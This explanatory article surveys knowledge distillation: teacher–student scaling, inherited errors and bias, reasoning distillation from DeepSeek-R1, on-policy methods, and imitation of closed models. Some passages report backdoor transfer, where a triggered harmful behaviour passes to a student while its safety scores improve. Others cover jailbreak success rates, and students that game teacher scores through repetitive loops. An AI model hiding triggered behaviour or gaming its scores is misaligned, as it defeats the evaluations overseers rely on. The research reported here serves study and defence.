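$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of text, and $r$ compares the two. $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, which measures how far the student falls short of the teacher, so the sum is U-shaped.

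Take a student with 198 million parameters and 128 billion tokens. A teacher with 2.72 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, has a loss of 2.175. With the published constants, the three factors in the second term are 0.138, 0.600 and 3.353. Their product is 0.277, so the student's loss is 2.452. The same calculation for other teachers, all with 20 training tokens per parameter, gives:

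| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 546 million | 2.51 | 2.54 |
| 975 million | 2.38 | 2.47 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.72 billion | 2.18 | 2.45 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.47 |

Ordinary training would give this student a loss of 2.48. The weakest teacher raises that loss, the middle ones lower it most, and the strongest lowers it less. The formula is typically off by up to about 1%, or 0.02 here, so the exact strength of the best teacher is uncertain, but the team also observed the U shape directly in its experiments.

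With equal computation, ordinary training can beat distillation. Running the 2.72-billion-parameter teacher on every token takes between four and five times as much computation as training the student. Using that computation for ordinary training on more text would lower the loss to about 2.43, better than any distilled student in the table. With only 4 billion tokens, distillation from the same teacher gives a loss of 2.58, compared with 2.79 for ordinary training on the same text and about 2.59 for ordinary training with the same computation. Below roughly this budget, distillation makes better use of computation.

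### Which mistakes pass on

When a task has two possible answers, the accuracies of teacher and student and how often they agree are enough to calculate how many mistakes they share. Stanton and colleagues distilled a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and the student on 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5%. Whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them was right, so only the student was right on 7.3% of reviews and only the teacher on 6.3%. When the teacher was wrong, which happened on 20.6% of reviews, the student repeated the mistake about two-thirds of the time, or on 13.4% of all reviews.

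Some of those reviews would mislead almost any model, so a control is needed here too. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared each student with networks trained without the teacher, and measured agreement separately on the teacher's right and wrong answers. When they found substantial transfer, distillation often raised agreement more on the wrong answers than on the right ones. The gap grew as the loss gave the teacher more weight. This may be partly a ceiling effect, because an accurate control already gives most of the teacher's right answers, leaving distillation little room to add more. The result shows that wrong answers transfer, but it doesn't establish that distillation does more harm than good.

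*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found a more favourable balance in jet tagging, the task of identifying which particle produced a spray of debris in a collider. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the student made more of its teacher's mistakes than it would have made without a teacher. Yet distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. It did harm in cases where the student alone would have done better than the teacher, because it pulled the student towards the teacher's errors.

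Correct labels can limit the mistakes a student inherits. If the loss gives weight $\lambda$ to the correct label and $1-\lambda$ to the teacher, the best-fitting prediction mixes the two in those proportions. *PCoreSet* (2025) uses this relation to analyse inherited bias. Suppose a teacher gives the right class a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.7. With equal weights, the mixture gives them 0.60 and 0.35, and the student gets the answer right. With a weight of 0.1 on the label, it gives them 0.28 and 0.63, and the student repeats the mistake. Unlabelled examples have no correct label to offset the teacher's mistakes. As *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) points out, a student can then keep getting closer to a faulty teacher while its own true error stops falling.

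A student language model can inherit its teacher's error in altered form. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted errors in teachers that wrote lists of product IDs, then had students write their own lists for the teachers to score token by token. One teacher cut its list off after the seventh item in 48% of samples, and its student learned to do so in about 25%. Another teacher replaced the seventh ID with a fixed, invented string in 18.5% of samples. Its student learned to abandon the real ID at that point but not to write the teacher's string, because the student could learn the rest of the string only after writing the beginning itself.

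These results suggest that a student is likely to copy errors that follow a strong, consistent pattern, especially if it isn't also trained on correct labels. It is less likely to copy scattered errors that come from noise, because it fits weak patterns poorly. A student is most likely to amplify its teacher's errors when the teacher has learned a general rule and some exceptions, and the student has the capacity only for the rule. This last point is an inference, but Busbridge and colleagues cite work by Lukasik and colleagues in which students amplified small teacher errors and lost accuracy on some parts of the data.

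### Inherited confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Stanton and colleagues found that when the teacher was an ensemble, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

A student's calibration also depends on what it copies from the teacher. In the study by Busbridge and colleagues, the teachers were well calibrated, with average errors of 0.4% to 0.6%, and so were students trained on their full probabilities. Students trained only on each teacher's most likely token were overconfident, and more training made this worse. If a teacher gives a word a 60% chance, a student that sees only the top choice never learns about the other 40%, so it becomes nearly certain of that word.

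A student that copies an overconfident teacher will be overconfident too. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B, an open language model. On the lowest-scoring tenth of questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 67.5%, but only 14.1% of its answers were right. A student trained on these stated confidences gave 75.6%, while one trained on estimates from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, gave 29.5%. The model's internal activity thus contained better information about its reliability than its stated confidence did. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) also used probes to train better-calibrated students, with a teacher that was 74.5% confident and 44.7% accurate.

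*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) recommends softening an overconfident teacher's probabilities before distillation. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), students learned from blends of two images, and the student of an accurate but overconfident teacher kept its accuracy and became better calibrated.

Distillation can also make a student overconfident when the teacher has information that the student lacks. Some methods show the teacher a worked solution while it scores the student's attempt. The teacher's high confidence is then justified, but the student learns to express the same confidence without having seen the solution. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) proves that such training targets overstate the student's chance of success. For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that researchers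 had hardly tested whether calibration passes to smaller students.

### Bias against groups

A simple bound, used in *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), limits how far a student's treatment of two groups can differ from its teacher's. Let $G$ be the gap between the groups' average predictions, and let $\bar s_g$ and $\bar t_g$ be the student's and teacher's averages for group $g$. Then

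$$G_{\text{student}} \le G_{\text{teacher}} + |\bar s_0-\bar t_0| + |\bar s_1-\bar t_1|$$

Suppose a teacher approves loans for 60% of one group and 50% of another. If the student's approval rate for each group is within three points of the teacher's, the gap between the student's two rates must be between 4 and 16 points. A close copy therefore keeps most of the teacher's bias, while a looser copy can reduce it or make it worse.

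Overall agreement is a poor measure of agreement within small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a student could disagree with its teacher on a fifth of that group while overall agreement fell by only one percentage point. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that standard performance scores can miss changes in a language model's fairness. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report such losses instead of treating a high score as proof of successful distillation.

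Removing a bias from the teacher doesn't reliably remove it from the student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that if a teacher had lost only part of its bias, its student could amplify the rest. Students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar kinds of data but often diverged widely on unfamiliar kinds, where models that rely on misleading shortcuts tend to fail. Agreement was higher when the teacher and student were closer in size.

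One remedy is to give more weight in training to the groups on which the student does badly, but this usually requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (2025) describes an alternative that needs no group labels. The method estimates how uncertain the predictions from the network's intermediate layers are and uses these estimates to adjust the weight of each training example.

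## Teaching small models to reason: copied solutions and scored attempts

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, but a language model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a hard maths problem, and each token depends on the ones before it. A developer who wants to teach a smaller model to reason this way therefore has to choose between training it on the teacher's solutions (off-policy distillation) and training it on its own attempts (on-policy distillation).

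### Copying DeepSeek-R1's solutions

The best-known off-policy case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning (RL) to teach a large model to reason. In RL, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An early version earned rewards only for correct final answers and the right format. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach.

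DeepSeek then turned such solutions into training data. It gave problems to a partly trained version of R1, sampled several solutions to each and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This produced about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some of them taken from the data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The maths solutions averaged about 6,100 tokens and the programming ones about 7,400. All 804,745 examples together contained roughly 4.3 billion tokens.

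DeepSeek trained the students by supervised fine-tuning on these texts, starting from open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It added no RL afterwards, although it expected RL to improve the students substantially.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
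| Student from Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student from Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student from Qwen, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student from Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student from Llama, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student from Llama, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

For comparison, Alibaba's own assistant version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.2 on AIME 2024. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o at maths, though it did much worse on science and programming. Maths made up about half of the training examples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 50.4 on AIME 2024 but 27.8 on the newer AIME 2025, while R1 fell from about 80% to 75%.

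DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It ran RL on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024 and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled student of the same size scored 72.6 and 57.2. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the RL model's AIME score to 60.0, still below the distilled student's single-attempt score.

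RL on smaller models had mixed results. In early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters hardly improved and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter maths model later trained with RL scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version of that model. The distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5%, but it started from a newer Qwen model.

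These comparisons leave out the resources used to produce the teacher. Somebody has to find good ways of reasoning before a student can copy them, and DeepSeek concludes that further progress may still require stronger base models and more RL. But the method is simple for anyone with access to the solutions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys several groups that tried to reproduce the students by collecting their own sets of checked R1 solutions and fine-tuning on them.

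### Exposure bias

R1's students train on text written by R1, but when they solve a problem they have to continue from their own text, so early errors can compound. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

A simple calculation shows why it matters more for long answers. Suppose a student goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ tokens and never recovers, so every later token is also bad. The chance of going wrong somewhere is about $\epsilon T$, and on average half the answer is still to come, so the expected number of bad tokens is about

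$$\epsilon T \times \frac{T}{2} = \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

If a student makes an error once every 10,000 tokens and never recovers, it produces on average half a bad token in a 100-token answer but about 50 in a 1,000-token answer. A student that recovered immediately would average only 0.01 and 0.1 bad tokens. The failure to recover is the source of the $T^2$ in the worst case that Song and Zheng describe, where $T$ is the length of the answer.

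Students of R1 did well with solutions of 6,000 tokens, although by this reasoning they should have struggled. One likely reason is that R1's solutions contain corrections. In a published example, R1 reaches a formula, writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", and rechecks its steps. Copying such passages gives a student some practice at recovering from mistakes, but only the kinds its teacher makes.

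Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in general. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) cites one group that doubts it is critical and several that found it produces poor text. The paper's remedy was to train the student on text the student had generated.

### Letting the student write

Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, borrowed the idea from robotics, where an expert labels the situations that a learner gets itself into. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation, works as follows:

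1. Start with a student that supervised fine-tuning has already made competent, so that the teacher has something useful to score.
2. Choose $\lambda$, the share of training that will use the student's own text. For each batch, draw a random number to decide which kind of text to use.
3. If the batch is to use the student's text, give the student a set of prompts and let it write complete answers at a temperature of 1. Otherwise, take answers from a fixed collection by people or the teacher.
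4. Run the teacher over each answer. At every position, record the probabilities it gives to the next token after the text so far, including any mistakes.
5. Measure the divergence $D$ between the teacher's and student's probabilities at each position, average it over the answer, and take a gradient step that reduces it.

The complete loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fixed text}}[D] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{student's text}}[D]$$

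This is ordinary distillation when $\lambda = 0$ and fully on-policy distillation when $\lambda = 1$. The gradient is computed with each written answer held fixed, so it changes how the student continues from a given point but doesn't directly reward the student for reaching points where agreement with the teacher is easy.

The team tested the method on T5, an older family of language models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy distillation improved results 2.1 times as much as the usual methods on summarising news, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school maths problems. The smallest student needed only 5% of the news articles, and no human-written summaries, to beat ordinary distillation on the full data set. On the maths problems, accuracy generally rose as the share of student-written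 text increased beyond a quarter. Gains on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning were only one or two percentage points.

### Two directions of KL

The choice of divergence matters when the student is too small to match its teacher. Suppose two next tokens are equally good and a third is bad, so the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One student might spread its probability almost evenly, while another might concentrate it on the first token.

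| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$, weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the second student heavily for giving a low probability to a token that the teacher often uses. That token contributes $0.49 \ln(0.49/0.08) = 0.89$, which the first token partly offsets. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, weights each token by the student's probability. The first student's frequent use of the bad token now contributes $0.33 \ln(0.33/0.02) = 0.93$, and the second student gets the better score.

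The difference grows over a long answer. Over ten such choices in a row, the first student has about a 2% chance of avoiding the bad token every time, while the second has about an 82% chance, the same as the teacher. But the second student writes the same thing nearly every time. Agarwal and colleagues found this trade-off in their summaries, where moving from forward towards reverse KL improved quality at high sampling temperatures but reduced variety. The best choice depended on the task. Forward KL worked well for school maths, while reverse KL was much better for training a model to follow general instructions.

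Reverse KL also has a practical advantage, because a developer can estimate it from the student's own tokens. Each token gets the score

$$a_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

In the example, the first student gets −2.80 when it picks the bad token and +0.37 or +0.40 when it picks a good one. Its average score is −0.67, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Standard RL software can then train the student, using these scores as rewards.

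A compromise is to compare only the few most likely tokens at each position. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* notes that forward KL then uses the teacher's most likely tokens, while reverse KL uses the student's.

### Scores and compute

Alibaba used both kinds of distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models. The students first trained on answers from larger models, then wrote their own answers and learned to match the teacher's logits on them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, compared this second stage with RL. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter student after the first stage and used only maths and programming prompts.

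| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing time, though that figure doesn't include training the teacher. Yang and colleagues also argue that it widened the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the distilled student solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 and 86.7% of AIME 2025. Both before this stage and after RL, the figures were 90.0% and 83.3%. Each year's exam has 30 problems, so the evidence is one extra problem solved per exam. Alibaba used the same two stages for its small image-and-text models, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical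 Report* (2025).

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced the result with a simpler method that scores only the tokens the student chose. The company first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts with written solutions, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. Reaching 70% with on-policy distillation then took about 150 training steps and 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from earlier progress, the company estimated that reaching 70% by copying more solutions would take another 1.6 million prompts.

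On that estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth as much compute as training on written solutions if those solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth as much if the teacher still had to write them. The size of the saving depends on the extrapolation, but part of it comes from having the small student do the slow work of writing while the large teacher only reads each answer once.

The scores also contain more information than an RL reward. In RL, the reward for a wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't show where in several thousand tokens the mistake was. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and the company estimated that this took 50 to 100 times less computation. In another test, a student came close to its teacher's AIME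 score after training on 5,120 different attempts at a single prompt. With RL, a model trained on one prompt often just memorises the answer.

In one example, the question is how many ice cubes remain whole in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as pure arithmetic. The teacher gives low scores to the tokens that begin the misleading steps. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from what the student has already written.

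Distillation may fail even when the teacher is more accurate than the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that success requires the teacher and student to reason in compatible ways, and the teacher to offer abilities that the student did not encounter in training. A larger model from the same family, trained on the same material, may offer no such new abilities despite its higher scores.

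### Models that teach themselves

The teacher can also be the same model with more information. In context distillation, a developer gives a model a helpful prompt $c$, such as a page of instructions, and trains a copy to produce the same probabilities without it:

$$D\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the user's request and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the instructions ask for short answers in French, the student learns to answer that way without reading the instructions each time.

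On-policy self-distillation, which attracted a lot of research in 2026, applies this to reasoning. A copy of the student with the worked solution in its prompt scores the student's attempts, so no larger model is needed.

A drawback is that, besides giving the copy the answer, a tidy solution may make it prefer different wording, or fewer doubts and checks. In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, nrehiew warns that some of the tokens with the largest differences may reflect only style, so the signal is plentiful but noisy. The title of *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) names the two possible sources of what a student learns this way. One possible consequence is the false confidence described in *The Illusion of Certainty*. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a study of why self-distillation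 sometimes damages reasoning.

An earlier version of a model can also teach a later one. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents so that the model could answer questions about them. Training on documents alone raised the model's score on such questions from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 45%. Mixing in 30% chat data gave 36% on the document questions and 79% on instruction-following. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B to teach the new model by scoring its answers to ordinary chat prompts. Instruction-following recovered to 83%, and the score on document questions rose to 41%.

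Fine-tuning a model on its own answers didn't have this protective effect. When the company did this with Qwen3-32B, the model became worse at following instructions. Any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so each training step changes the model a little, and the fixed answers gradually become less like what it would now write. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new text and the teacher stays the same, so training always pulls the student back towards the teacher.

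### Many specialists, one student

A developer can also train separate copies of a model to specialise in fields such as maths, programming and using tools, then combine them. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, one student writes answers to prompts from all these fields, and the specialist for each field scores them. A blog post by the company VESSL AI summarises the method and lists problems with the alternatives. Averaging the specialists' weights can fail to reproduce their abilities. Training the student on their written answers brings back exposure bias. Running RL on all fields together can improve one at the expense of another, and running it on each field in turn makes the model forget earlier ones. Training specialists separately also lets teams work in parallel.

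Several leading open models use on-policy distillation in some form. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) name Qwen3 and three models whose reports appeared in 2026: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Thinking Machines Lab cites DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as an example of distilling from specialists.

### What else changed in the students

A model can score well on reasoning and still be weak at other tasks. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* tested R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's assistant of the same size.

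| Test | Meta's assistant | R1's student |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.8 | 89.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.3 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.8 | 42.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 59.0 |
| Following instructions over several turns (Multi-IF) | 52.1 | 27.0 |
| Calling tools (BFCL) | 49.6 | 21.5 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 30.1 | 17.6 |

The two models had different fine-tuning, so this comparison can't show that the student lost the skills it lacks. It may never have acquired them. DeepSeek's examples were nearly all single exchanges, and the company warned that this could limit R1 in longer conversations. Distillation doesn't always lead to such weaknesses. Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba distilled for a broader set of skills, scored 93.4 on MATH-500, 72.5 on IFEval and 56.6 on BFCL, with about a fifth as many parameters.

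R1's students also missed some safety training. DeepSeek collected the reasoning examples before R1's last round of RL, the one that rewarded harmless answers, and gave the students no such round of their own. Even the finished R1 depends heavily on a separate filter. Without it, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of plainly worded test requests and 85.9% of jailbreak prompts, which rephrase a request to get around a model's safeguards. With the filter, the second figure was 4.3%. Distillation can't pass on a filter that sits outside the teacher, so anyone who runs a student needs to add one. (A later section covers political censorship in students.)

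On-policy scoring can pass on hidden harmful behaviour while improving the student's ordinary refusals. Song and Zheng describe an attack in which the teacher behaves harmfully only when a trigger phrase appears, and some of the distillation prompts contain that phrase. The student learned the triggered behaviour but became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so a normal safety test would have shown an improvement. Limiting the size of the scores delayed the transfer in some models but didn't reliably stop it. The attacker must control both the teacher and the prompts, so the attack doesn't show that such behaviour arises by accident.

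Factual errors can pass on just as directly. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small teacher to write "tha" in place of "the", and its students wrote "tha" more often than control students did. A more realistic problem is a teacher that invents facts. Agarwal and colleagues note that distillation alone may not make summaries more accurate, because large models also add claims that the article doesn't support. They therefore combined on-policy distillation with a reward for supported claims:

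$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[D]$$

A larger $\alpha$ produced summaries closer to the human-written ones but improved factual accuracy less. With suitable settings, the student's summaries were more accurate than those of a teacher twelve times its size. A reward from outside the teacher can thus correct faults that the student would otherwise copy.

Students also learn to write long answers. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, compared with 711 tokens of output for GPT-4o, and R1's students trained on solutions of this kind. On-policy training can make answers much longer still without improving them. Yu and colleagues trained one student whose answers averaged 22,395 tokens, mainly because it had learned to repeat itself.

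### Teacher hacking

In RL, a model hacks its reward when it finds answers that score highly but have little real merit. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the student's behaviour has high probability under the teacher. The student can still behave badly if the teacher assigns high probability to bad behaviour. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student could get closer to its teacher while moving away from what the teacher was meant to represent.

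Normally nobody can measure the second distance, because the ideal set of answers is unknown. The team therefore treated the answers of a third model, with 3 billion parameters, as ideal and called this model the oracle. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student first trained on 25,000 of the oracle's news summaries. The student then trained for 50 passes on the teacher's summaries of 200,000 articles, learning to match the teacher's full probabilities.

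On articles outside the training set, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also stop matching its teacher on new articles. The rise was small, less than about one unit on a distance of roughly 19.

Several changes prevented or reduced it:

- Generating new answers for every pass removed the effect, whether the teacher or the student wrote them.
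- Stopping after one to three passes avoided it.
- With a fixed number of answers, using more varied prompts helped. Training on a fifth of the articles, with five summaries of each, made the hacking worse.
- With a fixed set of prompts, two or three teacher answers to each prompt worked better than one.

New answers from the teacher worked as well as the student's own, so the protection came from variety in the data, and on-policy training is only one way to get that variety. Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign of hacking that can be checked without an oracle. With fresh data, the student's distance from its teacher followed a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The curve for fixed data left that line at about the point where hacking began.

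On-policy training has a different weakness, which Yu and colleagues call student-induced teacher hacking. The teacher scores each token based on what the student has already written. Once the student has repeated a sentence several times, another repetition is the most predictable continuation, so the teacher scores it highly. In one case the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Sixteen repetitions of a phrase reduced the KL divergence between the two models by a factor of 63, and when the team had the teacher continue from such a loop, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. During training, the share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

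High agreement can therefore mean that the student has nothing useful to learn from the teacher. Yu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter student on only some of its tokens. Its average maths score rose from 6.9% to only 7.2% when it trained on the 60% of tokens where the models agreed most, but to 14.6% when it trained on the 20% where they disagreed most.

They traced the remaining difficulty to the two directions of KL. When the teacher gives a token almost no probability, the score $a_t$ can become hugely negative, and the worst 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the total gradient. They replaced $a_t$ with $2(e^{a_t/2}-1)$, which is almost the same for small differences but never falls below −2, so a score of −10 becomes about −1.99. The opposite problem is that the student can miss good tokens. Those that were likely under the teacher but unlikely under the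 student had a median probability of about 0.0002 under the student, so a handful of attempts would almost never include them. To address this, they added forward KL on the teacher's most likely tokens. Together, the two corrections raised the student's score to about 20% and cut the average answer from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens.

A poor starting point can have the same effect as a flawed score. Before training began, *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranked a student's answers by the teacher's average score. In one pairing of models, the highest-scoring answers were more often correct and had no severe repetition. In another, they were less often correct, and some were severely repetitive. These faulty answers were rare at first, but the teacher scored them highly, and training made them common until the student collapsed. Two larger teachers led to a similar failure. The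 student recovered when the faulty answers were left out of training, and a student that went through a warm-up stage never collapsed.

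## Copying a closed model from its answers

Customers of ChatGPT or Claude normally get only text, without the token scores that on-policy distillation needs. In 2023, text seemed to be enough to copy a closed model. Stanford's Alpaca and a similar model, Vicuna, were versions of Meta's open model LLaMA that were trained on answers from OpenAI's models to follow instructions. Vicuna's developers said it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry began to think that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

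### Style without the knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, gathered from public sources. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

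Benchmarks gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31, the results were:

| Base model | Before imitation | After general ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 questions like those in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on general conversations lowered the models' scores on the test, while narrow training raised the larger one's score most of the way to ChatGPT's. Format may explain some of this, because the test counts only exact matches, which penalises chatty answers, and the 6,000 invented questions used in the narrow training can't have contained many of the facts being tested. Gudibande and colleagues think that fine-tuning mainly helps a model bring out what it learned in pretraining. Using a larger base model improved scores on tests of general knowledge and programming,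 but adding more conversations did not.

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style very well. The researchers used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as the baseline, because two answers from ChatGPT don't match perfectly.

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
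| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, the imitator was asked how one family of reinforcement learning methods improves on another. Like ChatGPT, it produced an overview, a tidy list of differences and a summary, but what it said was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject will easily miss the errors. The team also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends.

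### What text can and cannot carry

It is tempting to conclude that text is simply a poor substitute for probabilities. But when a model samples an answer, each token is a draw from its probabilities $q$. A student with probabilities $p$ that trains on the drawn token $y$ has an expected loss of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y)] = -\sum_a q(a)\log p(a)$$

which is the same cross-entropy that soft targets give. On average, sampled text therefore pushes the student in the same direction as the full probabilities would, as long as the provider samples at a temperature of 1. It is just much noisier. A token with a probability of 2% turns up once in 50 draws, and it takes nearly 800 draws at the same position to estimate that 2% with a standard error of half a percentage point. A teacher that exposed its logits would supply the exact figure in one pass.

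So training on sampled text should transfer common behaviour well and rare behaviour badly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found roughly this pattern. Its teachers had a planted backdoor that made them refuse almost every time a trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on text sampled from these teachers inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' logits could inherit substantially more. Behaviour related to benchmarks transferred with both kinds of training.

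DeepSeek-R1's own students trained on about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest run in 2023, and started from stronger base models. Many of their examples were complete reasoning traces, which show a procedure the student can use on new problems, while the answer to a factual question conveys little beyond that fact. The students' large gains in maths show that text alone can pass on real ability. But the gains were largest in subjects that the data covered heavily, which agrees with the 2023 finding that narrow imitation works better than broad imitation.

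### The accusations of 2026

Owners of closed models now usually hide their models' reasoning traces, and several accusations against Chinese companies concern attempts to obtain them. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this after R1 came out in early 2025. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs.

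Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which alleged that three laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. The company attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said its evidence included account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

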